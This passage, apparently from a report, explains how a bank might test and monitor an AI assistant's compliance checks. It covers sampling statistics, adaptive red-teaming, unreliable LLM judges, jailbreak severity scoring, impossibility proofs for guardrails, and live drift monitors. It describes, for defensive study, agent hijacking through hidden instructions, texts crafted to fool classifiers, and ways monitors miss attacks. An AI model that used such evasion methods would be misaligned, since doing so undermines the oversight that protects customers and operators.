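Suppose the check processes 1,000,000 replies in a month and flags 10,000. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged replies and find 40 violations, which suggests 800 among all 10,000. They also read 3,000 of the approved replies and find one violation. Because they read only one in 330 of the approved replies, that one violation suggests 330 false passes. The estimated recall is 800 ÷ (800 + 330), or 71%.

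This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single find. The true number of false passes could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 1,800, which would put recall between 30% and 99%. Reviewers can narrow the range without reading far more text by sampling extra replies that scored just below the threshold and weighting the counts to correct for the uneven sampling. They still need to include some low-scoring replies, since a check that is badly wrong about a kind of advice may score it close to zero.

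### How many trials are enough?

If a check misses a share *p* of violations, the chance that it misses none in *n* random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 violations with no false pass, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the check misses no more than about 1% of such texts. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. Even a few false passes raise the limit noticeably:

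| False passes found | Upper limit after 300 trials | Upper limit after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

These limits apply only to violations. If the bank instead took 300 random replies from live traffic, where one in 1,000 breaks the rule, there would be a 74% chance that the sample contained no violations, in which case even a check that was switched off would record no false passes.

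The trials must also be independent. If the 300 texts are really 30 texts with ten rewordings each, and the check always gives the same result for all rewordings of a text, the bank has run only 30 trials and the limit is 9.5%. If the 300 violations are split equally among five categories, a perfect score gives a limit of about 5% on the miss rate in each category. A bank that wants a 1% limit for every category needs 300 violations in each.

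A low miss rate is less protection against someone who can try again. If each try has a 0.5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ = 63%

Such a check would also have a 22% chance of getting through the 300-trial test without a single false pass.

Real tries are rarely independent. Sending the same text 200 times to a check that always gives the same verdict amounts to one try. But an assistant may reply differently each time, and Srivastava and colleagues note that a success rate from one session may not hold in the next. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* describes government tests of whether hidden instructions could take over an AI agent. When the testers repeated their attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Two independent tries, each with a 57% chance, would already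 succeed at least once 82% of the time. If the testers made more than two tries, some attacks must have worked nearly every time and others almost never.

The 1% limit and the 63% both assume that the chance of success is the same on every try, so neither applies to a tester who adapts. A tester who notices that the check reacts to fund names will leave them out of her next message. Her chance of success might rise from 0.5% on the first try to 30% on the fiftieth, when she is using a kind of text that was not in the bank's random sample.

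The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against attacks from earlier tests, but that the attack success rate rose sharply when testers developed new attacks specifically for it.

### Searching adaptively

People or software can search for failures. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system from Microsoft Research that gives three roles to separate language models. A Challenger writes a test, a Target responds, and a Judge decides whether the response is a failure. The system stores the result and uses it to choose the next test.

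To choose a category, it uses a method called Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each category and tests the one with the highest number. The draws come from a distribution that depends on the results so far:

draw for a category = random value from Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

At the bank, the position after 30 tests might be:

| Category | Tests | False passes | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
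| Direct recommendation | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Advice spread over several replies | 10 | 2 | 25% |
| Advice in other languages | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The Challenger will probably try the untested category next. If ten tests there find nothing, that category's average draw falls to 8%, and the Challenger mostly returns to testing advice spread over several replies. It also has to vary features such as language, format or the customer's role, so it doesn't keep submitting copies of one successful test. Each record includes the test's source, so a reviewer can trace how the Challenger arrived at it.

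In one experiment, the Target was always the model Kimi K2.6, and seven models took turns as Challenger and Judge. When the researchers replayed stored prompts unchanged, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the Judge. With adaptive search, it ranged from 8.1% to 77%. The choice of Challenger accounted for about 74% of the variation and the choice of Judge for about 6%. The failure rate averaged 58% with GPT-5.5 as Challenger and between 13% and 26% with each of the other six models.

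A bank that used one of the weaker Challengers could therefore conclude that its check was good when the tester was poor. The experiment tested a model rather than a separate check, and it counted invented facts and needless refusals as failures, along with harmful answers. But the same problem would arise with any target. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their rates, like those of any red team, do not estimate how often failures occur in real use.

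The most useful product of an adaptive search is a list of distinct weaknesses, with the effort each one took to find. Ten rewordings of the same trick count as one weakness. If the bank also wants a statistical claim, it should count testers rather than tries. Suppose five testers each search for ten hours and none succeeds. At 95% confidence, the chance that another tester from the same pool would succeed in ten hours could still be as high as 45%.

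### When a language model scores the results

An adaptive search can produce thousands of replies, and testers often use an LLM judge to decide which of them break the rule. The judge is separate from the check under test, but it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how far to trust these scorers. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from a public collection to four open models, using five methods of attack. One judge picked out the responses that it considered harmful. People then rated 6,642 of those responses on a scale from 1 (refuses and explains why) to 5 (complies fully), and counted 3 or more as harmful. Only 1,437 were, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently by mistake.)

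Four other judges then labelled a balanced sample of 2,746 responses. Their average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Performance varied with three kinds of distribution shift:

- **Attack:** the method of attack changed the style of the responses, and with it how hard they were to judge.
- **Model:** on responses to plain, unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model.
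- **Data:** some requests were much harder to judge than others. Keeping only the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%.

A different threshold would not have helped much. In one set of tests, a judge's ability to rank harmful responses above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement between the judges did not guarantee a correct verdict, because on some requests they were almost unanimous and wrong.

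The title overstates the problem somewhat. People labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The four judges would presumably do better on the full range of responses. But the doubtful responses largely determine a reported success rate, and about four-fifths of those the first judge counted as successes were not harmful.

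A judge's false alarms most inflate the measured success rates of attacks that generate many responses and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

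The bank's scorer would receive a similar selection of hard cases. It gets only replies that the advice check has approved, so the obvious violations are already gone. A scorer that finds 95% of ordinary violations may find far fewer of the violations that remain. If the bank used the same model with the same instructions as both check and scorer, the bank would find almost no false passes, because the scorer would repeat the check's mistakes.

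### Labels from people

People therefore have to label at least a sample of the approved replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 assignments they reviewed. At the bank, two compliance officers could label each reply separately, and a third could settle disagreements. The bank should report how often the first two disagreed, since a check can't be expected to apply a rule more consistently than the experts.

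The officers should not see the verdict of the check or the scorer while labelling, because seeing a verdict draws people towards agreeing with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which studies whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict.

In the same study, the judge made eight errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so its 24 wrong verdicts changed the total by only eight. That total may be accurate enough for estimating a rate, but the bank's engineers also need to know which replies broke the rule.

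### Correcting for the scorer's errors

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to correct a rate measured by an imperfect judge. The formula, which dates from 1978, uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attempts that it marks as failed.

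corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the scorer reports that 10% of attempts succeeded, and it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected rate is:

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75 = 6.7%

With 3,000 attempts, the numbers would be as follows:

| | Real successes (200) | Failed attempts (2,800) |
|---|---|---|
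| Scorer says "success" (300) | 160 | 140 |
| Scorer says "failure" (2,700) | 40 | 2,660 |

Nearly half of the reported successes are wrong, even though the scorer correctly labels 95% of failed attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the scorer's precision. Here that would give 10% × (160 ÷ 300) = 5.3%, which is too low because it removes the 140 false successes without adding the 40 real ones the scorer missed.

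The bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. If people have labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 11%. With 900 labelled failures instead of 100, the interval shrinks to between about 4% and 9%. The extra failures help because most attempts fail, so a small error in specificity affects many of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

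With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated the specificity for one catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

A poor scorer causes a similar problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, before trusting the result. The denominator is 1 for a perfect scorer, 0 for one that guesses, and 0.75 for the bank's scorer. As it approaches zero, dividing by it turns small errors into very large ones.

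Reusing a scorer's measured figures for a different system is also risky. Suppose the bank updates its assistant, and the new version gives advice more indirectly. The true success rate is still 6.7%, but the scorer now recognises only half of the real successes. It reports 8%, and correcting this with the old sensitivity gives 4%. The bank would wrongly conclude that the update had cut false passes by 40%.

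Fiedler found an error of this kind in real data. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 on this measure for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, using a single set of figures for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. The bank should label a new sample of replies for each version it wants to compare.

### Effort as a measure

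When skilled testers nearly always succeed, the time they need can be more informative than whether they succeed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to find a method that got one system to answer a wide range of forbidden questions about biological misuse. The other system took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI has found such a method for every system it has tested.

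The 40-fold difference is between two systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not mean that safeguards in general improve 40-fold in six months. UK AISI reports much less progress elsewhere, and some recent systems still fell to simple, widely known methods. More capable models were not reliably safer. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into their defences.

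The time also depends on what is already public. The ten-minute test used a known weakness, while the seven-hour test required a new method. If someone published that method, the next tester might need only minutes. New tools can also shorten the time. Red-teamers had little success in some 1,700 hours against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, but according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, UK AISI developed a stronger automated method the following month.

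For its own test, the bank should record the time every tester spent, including those who found nothing. Suppose two of the four testers succeed, after two and five hours, and the others give up after ten. The average successful time is 3.5 hours, but this leaves out the two testers who failed. Reporting that two of the four succeeded within ten hours is more accurate. The bank should also describe the testers, because a compliance officer who knows the advice rule may find gaps that a security specialist would miss, and vice versa.

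Public competitions bring in many more people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to take over AI agents built on 13 models. The participants succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others.

The researchers then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on a robust model were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. A company with a small budget might therefore learn most from attacks that succeeded against robust models.

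A competition is a poor way to estimate an error rate, since the number of successes depends partly on the prizes and on where participants choose to spend their time. The bank also can't publish its sanctions procedures for strangers to study. It could hold a smaller contest among its staff, including branch employees, who know how customers ask about investments.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

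Once the testers have listed the weaknesses, the bank has to decide which to fix first. After the dispute over the Fable 5 bypass, Anthropic proposed a scale for grading ways around a model's cybersecurity safeguards. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Quartz, 2026). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

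The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors give points on four axes and add them up:

- **Capability gain:** how far the method takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
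- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated level 0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is very dangerous or if no fix will be available for a long time.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A method that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense for cyberattacks, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that repeats what a free tool already provides.

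But the rule gives the wrong answer for most compliance checks. A customer can easily find investment tips online, so a reply that recommends a fund gives her no new capability. The scale would put it at level 0, yet the bank has broken the terms of its licence and the customer may lose her savings. The same goes for a personal-data detector that leaves a customer's name in a message. A missed sanctions match lets someone do what he otherwise couldn't, but the axis measures skill at cyberattacks, not access to a bank account.

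Anthropic designed the scale for cybersecurity and calls it an early draft, so these are reasons for the bank not to borrow it unchanged. The axes also assume an attacker, whereas most of the bank's false passes would come from customers asking ordinary questions. The bank could adapt them like this:

| Axis in the draft | Question for a compliance check |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much harm does one false pass do, and can the bank undo it? |
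| Breadth | How many products, languages or groups of customers does it affect? |
| Ease of weaponization | How likely is an ordinary customer to trigger it by accident? |
| Discoverability | How easily could someone find it and use it on purpose? |
| (none) | How long would it take the bank to notice? |

The last question matters because a silent failure can do damage for months, as Starling's did. Suppose one weakness lets through about 330 pieces of indirect advice a month, while another took an expert nine hours to find and affects only the expert's own conversation. The bank should usually fix the first weakness before the second, even though the second is a more impressive discovery.

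The draft doesn't grade false alarms. The bank could rate them by how many customers they affect and how they harm each one, such as by delaying a payment or leaving a question unanswered.

### Reporting the results

The bank's final report might include a table like this one, with invented numbers. The limits in brackets are at 95% confidence.

| Category | Violations missed | Acceptable texts stopped | Adaptive testers who succeeded |
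|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recommendation | 0 of 300 (at most 1.0%) | 6 of 300 | 0 of 4 in ten hours |
| Timing | 3 of 300 (at most 2.6%) | 9 of 300 | 1 of 4, after six hours |
| Advice spread over several replies | 48 of 300 (at most 20%) | 15 of 300 | 4 of 4, all within an hour |

Overall recall is 94%, but every tester got the assistant to give advice in a longer conversation within an hour. Given these results, the bank could let the assistant answer single questions about its funds and send longer conversations about a customer's savings to a licensed adviser until the engineers have improved the check.

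## Is one round of red-teaming enough?

The bank's test in March covered one version of the advice check, with one rule and one range of funds. By autumn, the supplier may have updated the model behind the assistant, the bank may have launched two new funds, and customers may be asking about them in ways nobody tested. Testers disagree about how a company should find out whether its old results still hold.

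### The case for each approach

A fixed test, repeated perhaps once a year, gives results that can be compared. If the check missed 6% of a set of violations last year and misses 3% of the same set now, the check must have changed, because the texts have not. An auditor can rerun the test, its price and end date are known, and somebody has to sign the result. If a team instead replaces its test cases every week, it can always report progress, but nobody can tell whether the check improved or the cases got easier. A fixed test also suits a check that stays the same. If the bank runs a guard model on its own computers and doesn't change the model, the rule or the threshold, the guard should give nearly the same verdict on the same text next year.

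The case for continuous testing is that the texts a check reads change even when the check doesn't, and the March results don't cover later changes. Customers ask about new products, governments add names to sanctions lists, and attackers learn from one another. A regulator can also redefine investment advice, which would make some of the old test labels wrong.

Others argue that testing of either kind always lags behind use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, want developers to treat failures as normal, because no amount of testing removes them all. They borrow from "endpoint detection and response", in which security staff watch a company's computers continuously and follow a set procedure when something looks wrong. They list 14 categories of threat, including leaked data and model drift, and propose records to keep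 for them. For example, to trace instructions hidden in a retrieved document, the system would log which documents it retrieved, where they came from and when they last changed. Their position paper has no figures on how many failures such logs would catch.

Starling's failure supports both testing and monitoring, since either a trial customer or a count of alerts would have exposed it.

### Vassilev's impossibility argument

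If a set of checks could stop every forbidden prompt, a thorough enough test might confirm it once and for all. Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no finite set of guardrails can do this. The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs:

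1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n bits".
3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of that statement for some forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
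4. This search program would be short, because the only part that grows with n is the number n itself. Writing down n = 1,000,000 takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
5. The program would then print a prompt that only programs longer than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

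Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. This objection comes from reading the proof, not from a published critique. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a compliance check has to decide whether the prompt breaks the policy. The proof even assumes that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, since the search in step 3 goes through them one by one. Vassilev also defines the forbidden set as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof.

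Two crude checks show the gap. The first blocks every message with eight digits in a row, so a single rule stops infinitely many messages. The second blocks every message, so no forbidden prompt can get past it. It is useless because it also blocks every harmless message, but the theorem doesn't require a check to pass harmless messages. A proof about useful checks would need that requirement.

Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. It uses the same statement about program length, so it has the same gap. But even without a theorem, Vassilev gives good practical reasons to expect misses. A prompt can be as long as a shelf of books, and no organisation could test every text of that length. Language is also ambiguous. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Vassilev recommends continuing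 to search for new adversarial prompts and updating the policy to cover them, as do supporters of continuous testing.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit that applies more directly to filters. They require a filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out one that blocks everything.

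Their main proof uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computing to solve that nobody can shorten. The researchers construct a language model that solves puzzles in its prompts and follows the instructions hidden in them. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzles, and it can't distinguish a prompt that contains one from an innocent prompt. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

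Checking the output doesn't always help. One result shows that for any model, there could be a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even for a filter that uses more computing than the model.

These theorems show that such models can exist, but the researchers concede that the one they construct may be contrived. The proofs don't imply that the bank's assistant behaves like it. The theorem about fast filters doesn't cover a judge as powerful as the assistant, although Ball and colleagues reply that someone would then have to ensure that the judge was safe. The results also don't cover a check that reads the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's probe does.

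Even a correct impossibility proof establishes only that a check is imperfect, not whether it misses one violation in a billion or half of them. The proof is a reason not to treat a clean test as a guarantee, but it doesn't help the bank decide when to test again, because more testing can't remove the limit. That decision depends on how much the check and its inputs change.

### Updates that nobody announces

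A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the supplier changes it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) cite two examples in *Test Before You Deploy*. In 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that had affected Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the interface that developers use. One of them sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place. In an earlier study of GPT-4, the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. That measure is strict, since a model fails it by adding an explanation around correct code. But a change of format matters if another program reads the reply, as with an LLM judge's verdict.

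Chishti and colleagues propose that a company using a model should write down what the model must do, test each kind of risk separately and refuse any update that falls below a set standard. They tried this on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between models, while structured output often changed. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent update.

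That is weak evidence of an update, because the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in another even when the version hadn't changed. The researchers also scored some of the replies by hand and tested no compliance checks. But their main recommendation is sensible, because an average over all prompts can hide a decline in one category. Randomness also makes repairs hard to confirm. If a judge still wrongly approves a text 20% of the time after a repair, there is a 51% chance that it will block the text in all three trial runs.

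Some classifiers read a text's embedding, a list of numbers produced by a second model, instead of its words. If the supplier replaces that model, the same text gets different numbers and the classifier can fail. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) reports that such classifiers failed sharply once the embeddings had shifted by about 1–2%, and that their confidence scores became meaningless. It recommends retraining the classifier with every update to the embedding model. The shifts were artificial, so the result doesn't show how far an ordinary update would move the embeddings. If the bank uses a classifier of this type, it should at least stay on one version of the embedding model and rerun its tests before switching to another.

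### New kinds of request

The requests people send can change over time even if no model does. Most collections of requests lack dates, so they can't be used to test how well a detector works as both attacks and harmless requests change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) therefore provides a test set with dates.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measures how poorly a choice based on one set of requests can suit another. It studies safety routers, programs that choose which language model should answer each request. Researchers often compare a router with the best single model, but some pick that model using the test results, which a company choosing in advance would not have.

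In one experiment, Bhatti and Vaddina used 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They chose the model with the least harmful output on some of the requests, then compared it with the model that did best on the rest. The table shows how much higher the chosen model's rate of harmful output was on the remaining requests, in percentage points.

| Models to choose from | Remaining requests picked at random | Remaining requests from new categories |
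|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 44 | 3.0 | 11.3 |

The choice made in advance was nearly as good as the choice made with hindsight on familiar categories, but much worse on new ones. The size of this gap depended heavily on which categories the researchers left out. Part of the gap is also luck, since the best of 44 models on a small set of requests may rank first by chance. The study also compares models that answer requests, not checks that screen them.

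Still, the bank could make the same mistake when it buys a check. A guard that ranked first on direct recommendations and timing might not be the best at catching advice spread over several replies. The bank can get some idea of how the guards handle unfamiliar cases by leaving one whole category out of the comparison and then testing them on it. A random sample of similar texts would be too easy a test.

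### What a live monitor can notice

The scores that a check gives to live traffic are available at once, while labels from people take days. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that uses only the scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 with an equal number from a normal period:

gap = the largest difference, at any score x, between the share of recent scores up to x and the share of normal scores up to x

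Suppose 90% of the advice check's scores are normally 0.2 or lower, but only 60% of the latest 100 are. The gap is then at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold, which Leong set by running the monitor on harmless traffic.

In the main experiment, each stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched entirely to a different kind of text, mostly harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every stream. When it used 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 texts after the switch. Leong counted an alarm as correct only if it came after the switch and the monitor raised none on a matching harmless stream.

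| Text after the switch | Classifier whose scores the monitor used | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of shifted text | Four classifiers | 694 of 800 runs |
| Real attack prompts from public collections | DeBERTa and Llama Guard | 17 of 20 runs |
| 22 texts designed to fool DeBERTa | DeBERTa | 2 of 40 runs |
| The same 22 texts | Llama Guard | 14 of 40 runs |

In the third row, DeBERTa gave most of the 22 texts a score near 0.01, about the same as harmless prompts, so its scores showed nothing unusual. A monitor of this kind can't detect violations that the check passes with high confidence, which are the ones the bank most needs to find. The last two rows reuse the same few texts, so they are poor estimates of a general detection rate.

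A sudden, complete switch is also much easier to notice than a gradual or partial one. In a simulation, the monitor detected a change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic changed. It would almost certainly miss a tenfold rise in the share of the bank's replies containing advice, from 0.1% to 1%. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% change after about 930 texts. However, when Leong tested it on varied harmless traffic, it raised false alarms about 7% of the time in one run and every time in another.

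The main monitor's false-alarm rate also rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless prompts came from several sources, such as fiction and programming. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using the varied prompts. The bank should therefore set the threshold using its own live traffic, including traffic from busy periods such as the end of the tax year.

Comparing two classifiers' scores can reveal some of the texts that fool one of them. Leong took 49 texts that DeBERTa had approved after an attack. Llama Guard's scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37 of them, and another classifier's did on 46. But when Leong attacked two similar classifiers together, with full access to both, both approved six of the 13 texts they had both originally flagged.

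The bank could also have an LLM judge review live replies, an approach Dussert (2026) favours in *Who judges the judges?*. Dussert argues that companies maintain a "compliance fiction" when they test a system once and assume it will keep obeying the rules. Dussert proposes a panel of judges, one for each legal requirement, with a person reviewing their disagreements. But in Dussert's own test on 49 labelled examples, the four small models agreed with the labels only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. If the test's yes-or-no questions have roughly equal numbers of each answer, the weakest model did little better than guessing. Continuously reviewing replies with judges this inaccurate would give the bank a false sense of control.

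Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and this counts towards the reply's length limit. In Leong's tests with a limit of 16 tokens, three such models from OpenAI and Google returned no valid score in 100 attempts each. The program reading their replies recorded a default score for the empty ones. One of the models needed a limit of 46 tokens to give valid replies to harmless prompts half of the time, and 117 tokens to do the same for attack texts. A limit tested only on harmless prompts could therefore be too low for the monitor to detect attacks.

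Live monitoring is therefore good at finding large, sudden changes and checks that have stopped working. To find quiet false passes, the bank still needs testers and people who read replies.

### A working loop

The evidence supports testing again whenever something important changes, and repeating the same full test at longer intervals to compare results. Yearly testing isn't enough by itself, because an update made the day after the test would go unexamined for a year. But retesting everything every day would waste effort on parts that haven't changed.

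Zhou says the system should be tested again after a change of model or supplier, new instructions or retrieval settings, or a major update to the documents it uses. The bank needs a few more triggers for retesting.

| Change | Example at the bank | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier updates the assistant or the judge | Rerun all stored cases, then search for new failures |
| Instructions | Engineers reword the advice rule | Rerun all stored cases and write new pairs for the changed wording |
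| Documents | New help pages describe two new funds | Test questions about those funds |
| Policy | The regulator redefines investment advice | Correct the labels in the stored cases before rerunning them |
| Sanctions list | The government adds 40 people | Check that each name and several spellings raise an alert |
| Traffic | The assistant opens to customers who write in Polish | Add Polish cases and read more live replies |
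| Attackers | Somebody publishes a new method | Have testers adapt it to the bank's system |

To detect silent updates, the bank can run a small set of stored cases every night and record the model's name, the time and the verdicts. A sudden change in several verdicts would trigger a full run.

A rerun covers only known cases, so the adaptive testers should search again after a major change. They should do this without first seeing the earlier failures, because otherwise they may spend most of their time on variations of those failures. The bank then groups and ranks the weaknesses they find, as it did in March, and sets aside cases where the compliance officers disagree about the rule.

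The bank should next repair the weakness without breaking anything else, and should decide in advance what would count as breaking something. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for classifiers. When a monitor raises an alarm, people label examples with the same mix of traffic. Engineers adjust the classifier on some of these examples and test the result on others. They accept the adjusted version only if recall has not fallen, and false alarms have not risen, by more than a set amount from their levels before the change. If no version passes, people label more examples, up to a fixed budget. If the budget runs out, the engineers retrain the classifier.

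The bank could use a similar rule for the main weakness it found in March. Suppose it allows recall to fall by at most one point in any category and false alarms to rise by at most one point overall. The first row below comes from the March results, and the other two are invented.

| Version | Recall, advice over several replies | Recall, other categories | False alarms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
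| Current check | 84% | 99.5% | 3.3% | – |
| Blocks every fund name in long conversations | 98% | 99.5% | 11% | reject |
| Applies a clearer rule to the whole conversation | 93% | 99.3% | 3.6% | accept |

The rejected version catches more violations but stops over three times as many acceptable texts. It would look like the better repair if the test had no harmless cases. In practice, Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 bypass also raised false alarms. Bhatti and Vaddina found a similar pattern among models. The model with the least harmful output refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

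After accepting a repair, the bank adds the new failures and their harmless partners to the regression suite. It should also reset the live monitor, which may otherwise keep raising alarms about traffic that the check now handles. If possible, the repaired check should first run alongside the old one without blocking anything, so staff can examine cases where the two disagree.

The last part of the loop is the monthly sample of live replies, including approved ones. It is the only part that can find a violation that the testers didn't imagine and the check scored as harmless. Measuring rare failures takes a large sample, but even a small one may reveal a kind of advice that nobody tested. Zhou recommends deciding beforehand who reviews the results and which results block a release, because otherwise even a well-designed test may not lead to any changes.

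### What the loop costs

Reading live replies takes most of the time. The table compares a single round with a year of the loop, using invented but plausible numbers and one minute per text.

| Work | One round | One year of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Two people label 1,800 test texts | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Four testers search for ten hours each | 40 hours | 160 hours (four searches) |
| Staff examine verdicts that changed after an update | – | 40 hours (20 updates) |
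| One person reads 3,500 live replies a month | – | 700 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 960 hours |

The automatic part takes much less time. If each verdict takes a second, running all 1,800 texts three times takes an hour and a half. So a bank with a small budget should keep the automatic reruns and reduce the monthly sample. Reading 1,000 replies a month instead of 3,500 would save 500 hours a year, but the bank would find fewer rare failures. It could also devote a larger share of its reading to the riskiest conversations, such as those about pensions. Zhou similarly suggests testing high-risk features in depth and convenience features lightly.

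Another way to save time is to let a detector label new examples for its own retraining, which *JailbreaksOverTime* proposes because human labels are expensive. This may help the detector keep up with gradual changes. But if it confidently approves a new kind of violation, it would label those examples as harmless, and retraining on them could reinforce the mistake, so people should check at least a sample of the labels.

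### Overfitting to known failures

A regression suite gets less informative as engineers use it. Suppose they train the check on a suite of 200 past failures, and it then catches 196 of them, or 98%. On 200 new violations of the same kinds, it catches 150, up from 146 before training. The bank could conclude from the suite that it has nearly solved the problem, though customers would see almost no difference.

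The cause is the same as when a classifier's training data contains its test data, as happened to Górski and colleagues. The same problem can occur without training on the suite. If engineers try 30 versions of the judge's instructions and keep the one that scores best, they will have chosen it partly because it happens to suit the suite's texts.

The bank can look for overfitting by comparing recall on the suite with recall on new violations and watching for a growing gap. The private part of the test set helps for a while, but it becomes less secret each time the bank uses it to choose between repairs. The bank should replace some of the private texts every year and keep the rest so that it can still compare results from year to year.

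Zhou notes that static sets of test prompts become stale as models and usage change. A question about a fund that the bank closed two years ago, for example, takes up space in the suite and may hide a lack of questions about current funds. But the bank shouldn't delete a case just because the check has passed it 50 times. An update can bring back an old fault, and the suite's main purpose is to catch it.

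### What laws and official frameworks require

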